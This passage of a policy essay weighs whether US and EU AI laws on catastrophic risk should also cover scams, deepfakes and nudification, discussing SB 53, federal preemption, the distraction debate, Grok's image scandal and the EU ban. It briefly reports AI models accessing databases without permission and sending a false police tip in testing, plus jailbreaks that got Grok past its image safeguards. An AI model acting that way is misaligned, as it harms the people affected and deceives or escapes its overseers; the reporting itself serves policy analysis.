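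The expert report's own test for choosing risks does not clearly favour catastrophic ones either. The test is "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Nudification tools would pass it easily, since a search engine never let a schoolboy make a fake nude image of a classmate in seconds. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defends SB 53's list of dangerous capabilities by saying that each would once have required expert knowledge. That is true of designing a pathogen, but the list also included theft by deception, which has never required much expertise. The stronger justification is the scale and irreversibility of large disasters, but it depends on how likely they are. The committee's own hearing paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), calls the risks of frontier models "speculative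 and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic.

### A handful of companies

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaving startups alone. A regulator can get to know a group this small well, and the companies can afford evaluators and auditors. A law on voice cloning or nudification would have to cover a much larger and less stable group of app makers, many of them small or abroad. Duties that suit Google would be too heavy for some of these firms, and others would ignore them.

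In principle, then, a law can place a few strict duties on frontier developers, but the few that SB 53 imposes are not very strict. Bullock notes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make the company give more detail.

The group may not stay small, either. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, broadly supports SB 53, but its commentary *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in four years could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power, well below the legal threshold. The law would still cover older, less efficient models that were no more dangerous.

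Some dangerous AI systems are not large. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system so that it selected for toxic molecules instead of against them, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The Assembly committee cites this experiment in its case for regulating frontier models, but the system is closer to the smaller, specialised models that concerned Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

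These objections weaken the case for the computing threshold more than the case for focusing on catastrophe. Legislators could cover small chemistry models and still leave out deepfakes.

### What can pass

Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but supported it, partly because Congress needs a bill "that can actually pass". A bill that also covered scams, election deepfakes and sexual images would give more industries a reason to oppose it and legislators more to disagree about. The Reason Foundation likes SB 53's modest demands because it thinks disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and gives the state information it can use to write better rules later.

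California's record supports this only in part. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but it had also passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, and the governor later vetoed that bill. Both bills dealt with very large-scale harm. The main difference was that SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The comparison is good evidence that bills with lighter duties become law more easily, but weaker evidence about how many kinds of harm a bill can cover. Separate bills on deepfakes and chatbots did become law, though, and splitting them off may have helped.

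Narrowing SB 53 also had a drawback, because the signed law may not cover an AI agent's long campaign of fraud. In July 2025, the bill still counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered such a campaign. The signed law keeps only "incident", and a court could take the deletion as a sign that legislators did not mean to include campaigns.

Subramanyam described the federal bill as "only the first step". A second may not follow, and a Congress that has passed one AI law may feel less pressure to pass another. The bill itself also may not pass. In mid-August 2026, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, showed no action on it after its referral to committee.

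### Free speech

A rule against helping someone make a nerve agent seldom restricts anything people have a right to say, particularly when the law excludes information that is already public. Rules on political deepfakes are much harder to write. The First Amendment protects satire and many false statements, so someone has to distinguish a parody of a candidate from a deception. A developer that faced penalties for getting this wrong would have good reason to block every image of a politician.

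Even a law that only requires disclosure can be challenged in court when it concerns contested speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Developers could bring a similar challenge if SB 53 required them to publish their policies on political deepfakes, but the law's requirements on biological weapons are easier to defend.

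Free speech is a good reason to keep political deepfakes out of a frontier AI law, but it does little to justify leaving out scams and nudification. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or sexual images of real children, and several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images of adults without consent.

### Preemption

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. People who want strong state laws on deepfakes therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow federal bill, since a broader one might replace those laws with weaker federal rules. Bullock favours "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same matters and leaves other state laws in place.

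Congress could set minimum duties on present harms and let the states go further, and then even a broad bill would take no power away from the states. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard, and Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". As long as they require preemption in return for their support, it matters a great deal how much state law the bill preempts.

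Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE, Illinois's SB 315 and closely related laws. States would keep the power to:

- enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as the law of fraud;
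- regulate how people and businesses use or deploy AI, provided they put no duties on developers about training, evaluation or release;
- protect minors from harms that arise from the use of AI, including sexually explicit content;
- decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

The wording of the first exception could decide whether a state law against AI-made nudes qualifies. In Just Security's analysis of the White House's approach to preemption, the test is whether a law singles out AI systems. Such a law would fail because it names AI, but it could pass under the FRONTIER Act's version, where the only test is whether a law targets AI developers.

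The June 2026 draft had a much broader clause, which would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. It would not have affected state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports.

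If a state required image models to block sexual images of minors, its lawyers would call this a child-safety law about what a released product does, while a developer would call it a rule on development, because the surest way to comply is to remove certain images from the training data and train the model to refuse. Bullock expects courts would have looked at the law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

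On that approach, the answer would depend partly on the product. A company that runs its own image generator can add a filter after release, so the state could fairly argue that it was regulating deployment. Users can remove the filter from an open-weight model, so changing the training might be the only way to satisfy the law. The conflict would have been clearer for a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing CSAM or illegal deepfakes, which Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have displaced. He also thought it politically senseless to override popular child-safety laws with a bill that had no child-safety provisions.

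The July bill resolves the case in the state's favour. Its preemption clause covers only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so it does not reach a requirement to block images. The exception for minors would probably protect that requirement anyway, because it has no condition about duties on developers, unlike the exception for rules on use. For sexual images of adults, a state could rely only on the limited scope of the preemption clause. That should be enough, although a developer might argue that the condition in the exception for rules on use shows a wider intention to keep states out of model development.

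State incident-reporting laws are less secure. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and doesn't limit these to catastrophic risk. It also defines a developer as anyone who builds a model, whatever its size. If a state required the maker of an image app to report failures of its block on nudes of adults, the federal bill could displace that law, even though the bill would require no report from the company. The clause's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", supports a narrower reading, but the state would have to persuade a court to adopt it.

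Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a similar worry about state laws that protect patients and consumers. It also objects that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the market for independent assessors would take years to build. Congress could remove much of the doubt about state reporting laws by limiting the incident-reporting clause to catastrophic risk, as it already does for transparency and audits.

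## The case that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

Critics also object to the narrow laws because they think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

### Where the argument comes from

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as an early version of this worry. It became a public quarrel in 2023, after an open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on imagined futures and ignored what companies were already doing. Their examples included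 the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disagrees with the editorial, its editors called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

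The UK House of Lords later took a milder line and did not rule out catastrophe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. The paper itself argues that wealthy people in the global North choose which future suffering to worry about while people elsewhere already live with the effects of misinformation.

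### The critics' reasons

The moral argument is that known victims should come before hypothetical ones. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, list some known victims: a Slovak candidate whose voice was faked in audio that went viral during the 2023 election and, in two cases involving sexual images, minors in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and the singer Taylor Swift. They call such harms "neither speculative nor isolated", and no comparable list exists for mass death caused by AI.

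The contrast between present and hypothetical harms has weakened a little. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), describes risks of frontier models that were hypothetical a year earlier and are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. These incidents are still a long way from fifty deaths. But the moral argument also needs evidence that the two kinds of harm compete for attention, which a list of victims can't provide. A legislature does not have to rank the victims if it can pass both a deepfake law and a law on biological weapons.

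The political part of the argument concerns companies' motives. A law on remote dangers makes a developer write documents about events that will probably never happen, while liability for scams or deepfake nudes would cost it money at once. We would therefore expect a company that wants to look responsible cheaply to support the first and oppose the second. Anthropic's draft bill, which covers three routes to catastrophe, is at least consistent with this.

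The industry's record is more mixed than the theory predicts, though. The trade group NetChoice generally supported the June 2026 federal draft but attacked its "aggressive auditing regime" (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Large AI companies also fought SB 1047, which dealt only with very large-scale harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that examines the distraction argument premise by premise, points out that companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. Companies seem to prefer light rules to heavy ones, whichever harms the rules address.

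The practical part of the case is that legislators have short sessions and few expert staff, and frontier bills are long. The June draft of the Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages. If Congress passes only one large AI law in several years, the choice of subject matters a great deal.

Consumer and technology groups brought these complaints to the June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it gave up "existing and future" laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection and got nothing in return, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). "Existing" may overstate the draft's reach, since the draft spared laws on the use of AI, but the concern about future laws was reasonable. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected instead that without federal workers to enforce the rules, they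 would be "just words on paper". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the bill as a giveaway to the industry.

One of the complaints came from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that worries about catastrophic risk and liked the draft's attention to it. He still opposed the bill's preemption clause because state laws already "do far more for Americans" on child safety and consumer protection. His objection is some evidence against the idea that people who fear catastrophe lose interest in present harms.

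The distraction argument combines three claims that need different evidence and could each be true without the others. Talk of catastrophe might make the public care less about present harms, stop legislators from passing laws on them, or draw money and staff away from the agencies that deal with them.

### Does the public care less?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in 2024 with three online experiments involving 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

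Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

Reading the existential headlines mostly did not lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the difference in average ratings between those readers and the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

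| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
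| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the impact rating in Study 2, which only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, but Study 3, which was partly an attempt to replicate it, did not find one. The published p-value implies a plausible range in Study 3 from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. The two studies differed in design, though. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those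 in Study 3 rated them all. The body of the paper states the result more carefully than the title does, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

Sources disagree about how much the experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says they show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is also cautious, treating the result as evidence against distraction of individuals but leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented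 harms less visible.

The cautious reading is better because the experiment's design was limited. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas a voter may see stories about runaway AI for years. Participants could also rate every harm highly, but legislators don't have time to prioritize every harm. The experiment supplied the headlines, so it could not test whether editors drop stories about fake nudes to make room for stories about extinction. Finally, the present harms it covered were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, and the public may think about scams differently.

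Research on political messaging suggests that catastrophe is unlikely to distract the public much from present harms, because it doesn't hold people's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages describe harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They also argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public action. Their advice is meant for people who want stronger AI governance, and it implies that campaigners against catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about present harms, though scams and deepfakes are not among their examples.

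### Do legislators pass fewer laws?

In 2024 and 2025, California enacted one frontier law, SB 53, and the eight laws already described on digital replicas, AI-made CSAM, sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes. If bills on catastrophe crowded out bills on present harms, states that pass laws on catastrophe should have few laws on present harms.

Other states also have laws in the second group. In 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a proposed five-year moratorium on state AI rules. The committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists laws she said it would endanger, including election deepfake laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona. Adding these and the Texas law against building AI systems to produce CSAM or illegal deepfakes brings the second group to twelve laws in five states.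 There are three frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Twelve is a minimum, since many other states have laws on sexual or election deepfakes, but it is enough to show that laws in the second group are more common than frontier laws.

The order of events also counts against crowding out. Washington passed its deepfake law in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and California passed its eight in the following two years. This doesn't show that fear of catastrophe helped pass them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that ChatGPT set off both the boom in AI investment and the worry about existential risk, and it may well have set off the deepfake bills too. A count of laws also can't show whether legislators might have passed more deepfake laws without SB 1047 and SB 53 to argue over.

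Counting laws also gives very unequal laws the same weight. Courts have struck down two of California's eight. Montana's law applies only in the 60 days before an election and Arizona's only in the last 90, and in both states and Washington, a label disclosing the manipulation is enough to comply. In Washington the remedy is a lawsuit by the candidate, who may be busy and short of money during the campaign. If nobody sues, such a ban does much less than its title suggests. The frontier laws are weak in another way, since they mostly require disclosure, but they place continuing duties on named kinds of company, and an attorney general can enforce them. Twelve narrow or untested laws do not necessarily amount to more regulation than three frontier laws.

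The count also has a gap, since none of the twelve is mainly about fraud, the present harm with the largest recorded losses. The closest state laws are those on robocalls. Arkansas has banned recorded telemarketing calls from automated systems since 1981, and Louisiana has regulated them since 1991. These laws may cover a cloned voice on an automatic dialler, but not a chatbot that runs a romance scam over a messaging app. Legislators may think that general fraud law is enough, as defenders of narrow scope argue.

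Fraud provisions were left out of federal legislation in one case. Mollenkamp lists, among the lesser provisions of the June draft, penalties for certain financial crimes committed with the help of AI and for using AI to impersonate a federal official. These were separate from the frontier rules that became the FRONTIER Act. Critics could fairly cite this as a small example of displacement. It could equally be what ordinarily happens to parts of a 269-page draft, and the penalties might not have achieved much against criminals in Southeast Asia.

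Elsewhere, Congress has done more about present harms than about catastrophe. The Take It Down Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, became law in May 2025, before Congress had passed anything comparable on frontier models. The House passed an online child-safety package in the summer of 2026, and state legislators introduced hundreds of child-safety bills in 27 states in the first half of that year (Thayer, 2026, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*). Most of these measures have not become law, and many concern social media more than AI, but legislators as a group are clearly still paying attention to children's safety.

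The critics' claim was stronger by the autumn. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators discussing catastrophic risk were debating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If these talks produce the one AI law that the Senate has time for, people harmed by scams and deepfakes will get little from it. Thayer, who writes from the child-safety side, draws a different lesson from the Senate's limited time. He sees preemption as a bargain in which Congress should have to offer strong protections for children in exchange for a broad national standard. On that view, a large AI bill is an opportunity to address present harms, because its sponsors need votes.

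### Do agencies lose money and staff?

The agencies that study frontier models are mostly separate from those that pursue scammers and websites.

| Agency | Main work | Present harms | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Evaluates AI models and writes voluntary standards, with an emphasis on security | No particular duty | Cannot fine a developer or block a release |
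| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and researches their risks | A team on criminal misuse | Cannot fine a developer or block a release |
| EU AI Office | Oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act | Large-scale manipulation; sexual images if a developer judges them a systemic risk | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the act |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition | Fraud and deception; removal of intimate images by platforms | Investigates and sues companies |
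| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Telephone, broadcasting and other communications | Robocalls, including those with AI-made voices | Fines callers and orders networks to block calls |
| Ofcom | UK communications, including online safety | Fraud, CSAM and intimate images on online services | Fines services |

The first three would mostly be poor substitutes for the others. A specialist who tests whether a model can design a pathogen would not otherwise be tracing payments to a fake trading platform. Governments and AI companies mainly compete with each other for these specialists. For example, of the people who wrote the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires, and another has joined Anthropic.

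Budgets are harder to compare, because the agencies with wide remits do not report what they spend on AI-related harm. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, after which the centre's powers would have expired. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to vote the money. For 2024, Congress gave the FTC about $425 million and the FCC about $390 million. With its full $100 million, CAISI would have had about a quarter of either agency's budget, which is a lot for a body with no enforcement powers. But the FTC's money also pays for merger cases and the FCC's for managing the radio spectrum, so the comparison can't show which harms get more.

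Congress normally funds CAISI's parent department in one spending bill and the FTC and FCC in another, so extra money for model evaluations does not come directly from the budget for fraud cases. The FCC recovers its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, and Ofcom is also funded largely by fees. Ministers and legislators could still trade one agency off against another when they set overall spending limits. Public Citizen's complaint about missing enforcement staff was about the frontier rules themselves, which suggests that both kinds of agency are short of staff for the same reason.

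Britain offers some evidence that work on catastrophe can help with present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects include AI-made child abuse images. Both kinds of work require much the same skills, since a researcher who can get past a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents can try the same tricks with a request for a sexual image. Britain has also legislated on testing models for child sexual abuse material. But the government said when it renamed the institute that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which were among the main concerns of the critics of 2023.

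CAISI has made no similar move. The June draft would have had it examine security vulnerabilities, including those from adopting foreign models, and collect reports of catastrophic risk. Neither task would lead it to check whether an American chatbot helps a romance scammer. So the evidence for displacement here concerns the centre's choice of work, not money taken from the FTC.

### The White House accord and the October proposals

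The Trump administration has mostly avoided choosing between catastrophic and present harms in law, because it prefers voluntary commitments and lawsuits to new rules. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with the president on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

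Those terms cover how a company supervises itself and do not single out particular harms. The accord therefore neither excludes scams and sexual images, as SB 53's definition does, nor requires companies to address them. Whether audits cover these harms depends largely on the minimum standards for internal controls, which the White House expects by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check whether an image generator's block on nudes of real people works, but only if the standards require it or the company requests it.

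The administration's next step addressed harms far smaller than a catastrophe. In October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and put right any damage. The group was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). No catastrophic-risk law would cover a false tip. But the warning was about models that misbehave, whereas in most fraud and nearly all nudification the model does what its user wants.

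Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would make developers liable for scam scripts and fake nudes as well as disasters. Current law falls well short of that standard. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent, and courts may not know how to divide blame between a model's developer and the business that deployed it. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could commit acts that would be criminal if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable".

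On October 7, two Democrats made separate proposals, a draft bill on liability from Representative Lori Trahan and a framework on catastrophic risk from Senator Cantwell. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers both. Together, the two proposals address more than the narrow laws do.

Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That matters for present harms because the pensioner who loses her savings and the girl in the fake nude are both third parties, with no contract with the company whose model the offender used. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would not have to show that a company tested badly or ignored a warning,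 which they could seldom prove from outside. An ordinary claim for damages also has no threshold of fifty casualties or $1 billion.

Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes harms that developers' agents cause, and this focus limits the draft. She seems to have in mind cases such as an agent that collects payments for a business, invents a debt and frightens someone into paying it. It is much less clear that the draft would help when a person asks an image model for a nude or sends messages that a chatbot wrote. Most scams fall outside SB 53 because a human directs them, and that could limit the draft too. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is narrower. It would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

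Cantwell's framework is stricter about release than any of the American frontier laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write enforceable safety standards, and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. The standards would have to address the familiar dangers of cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself or escapes from testing environments. Government and outside experts would test the models continually.

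Cantwell's framework addresses present harms in a separate principle, on protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions. This covers more than SB 53, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) does not list fraud or sexual images of adults among the subjects included. Yet Cantwell defended state laws on election deepfakes and intimate images a year earlier, so her interest in catastrophe has not replaced her concern about present harms.

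Neither proposal was a finished bill when it came out. Trahan's was a discussion draft, and Cantwell's had no legislative text and left the penalties for later. Cantwell was also outside the negotiations on the AI bill that Senate Republican leader John Thune was preparing. A committee aide told Roll Call that her framework could become more than one bill, in which case its protections for children might have to pass Congress separately.

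## The case for making release rules cover present harms

Some critics want to keep the frontier laws' principle that developers should be responsible for what they release, but extend it beyond catastrophic harms. Their case is strongest for sexual images. A developer that blocks every realistic nude of a real person loses very little lawful business, and it loses none by blocking sexual images of children. Fraud is harder to stop this way. A phishing email reads much like a real email from a bank, so a chatbot that refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary office work. Restricting political deepfakes raises the free-speech problems already described. The laws that follow this approach therefore deal almost entirely with sexual images.

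### Grok's image editor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and runs it inside X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in public under the original. No small nudification site had ever attracted as much attention, according to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, who writes that users made countless sexualised deepfakes without consent, some of them of children.

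The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery* reports that the group put the total at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period and scaled up the result. The sample is large enough to make the 3 million figure precise to within about 1%, but the figure for children rests on only about 100 images, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

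The center's estimate depends more on how it defined "sexualised" than on how it sampled the images. It counted people in underwear or swimwear along with more explicit pictures. Because it examined the images without the requests behind them, it could not tell how many showed a real person who had not agreed. *The New York Times* made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which is still a very large number for a feature less than two weeks old.

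X first let only paying subscribers request images in replies, so anyone with a subscription could still commit the abuse. On January 14 its safety team announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Paying users could still use the rest of the image tool.

Governments and regulators had already begun to react, but only after the images had spread. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and lifted the blocks after X promised better safeguards. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under Britain's Online Safety Act on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another that week. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

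An ordinary safeguard test would almost certainly have shown the fault. Users did not need to disguise their requests, and a tester with photographs of a few consenting adults could have typed the same words. Even if Grok had refused nine requests in ten, far more than users seem to have found, a tester who made 50 independent attempts would have had about a 99.5% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

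It is less clear that any rule would have made xAI run that test, or act on it. The change was a new feature on a social network, so a law that required testing only for new models might not have covered it. A test also needs a standard for failure. If xAI considered bikini edits harmless fun, its testers would have recorded that the feature worked as intended.

Later problems were subtler. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard showed that Grok would make nude and violent images in response to a simple prompt that never asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The same trick had already worked on ChatGPT. Testers have to try disguised requests to find a weakness like this, so a company that made an honest effort could still miss it, but such a company could hardly have missed the January failure.

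### The European Union's ban

The European Union has gone furthest towards making safeguards against such images a condition of release. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained nothing on nudification. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban is unusually strict for a bill meant to help companies, and much of the rest of the package postpones or lightens other duties.

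The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies may not market AI systems that make CSAM, or that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. This plainly covers a nudification app, whose purpose is to make such material. It also covers a general image generator or chatbot if two things are true:

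- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

These rules don't depend on computing power, revenue, the number of victims or whether the harm comes from a single incident, so a three-person company with a small model has to comply, as does Google.

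The articles don't require a test, but I don't see how the provider of a general image tool could meet this standard without one. Somebody has to try more than once to make nudes of real people to find out whether they are a reproducible outcome, and has to count how often the safeguards fail in order to judge whether they are reliable. According to the regulation's recitals, the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Under the recitals, the provider should also allow for foreseeable ways around its safeguards. A company that had never tried to get past its own filter would have little evidence that it met these expectations.

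The recitals list measures a provider might use: removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, watching for abuse, and letting people report it. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it on its own website, could also follow up cases of misuse. Duties that continue after release matter because a jailbreak that nobody foresaw can become widely known within a day.

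This is still weaker than a rule that forbids release until a system has passed a test. No authority examines test results before release, and a provider can release an untested system and hope that its filters work. If the filters fail, though, the provider would find it hard to argue that its precautions were adequate, because it did no testing.

"Adequate" will be difficult to define. OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but Koever notes that users can get around those blocks. If users can bypass the best companies' safeguards, matching the state of the art means accepting some failures. The article refers to reliable prevention and the recital to sufficient reduction, so a court could set quite different standards depending on which it emphasised.

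The ban is also narrower than readers might expect from the Grok scandal. For adults, it covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or of intimate parts, which the recitals describe as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, or exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The recitals expressly exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini edits that the public associates with the scandal, even if they humiliated the women in them. Other laws, such as those on data protection or a person's image, may still apply.

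The regulation separately bans "deployers" from using any AI system to make this material, but the AI Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional reasons as a deployer. If a schoolboy uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a classmate, the AI Act applies to the company that sold him the tool, but his own conduct is a matter for criminal law.

### The first days of enforcement

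National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The AI Office alone supervises systems inside very large online platforms and most systems whose model and product come from the same company group, according to Cuatrecasas. Grok seems to fit both descriptions, so the AI Office would probably handle a repeat of January. National regulators would usually handle stand-alone nudification sites. In Germany, the regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which has received more than 40 new posts, according to Koever.

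The Commission's first move, on the day the ban took effect, was to send requests for information under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before final guidance exists.

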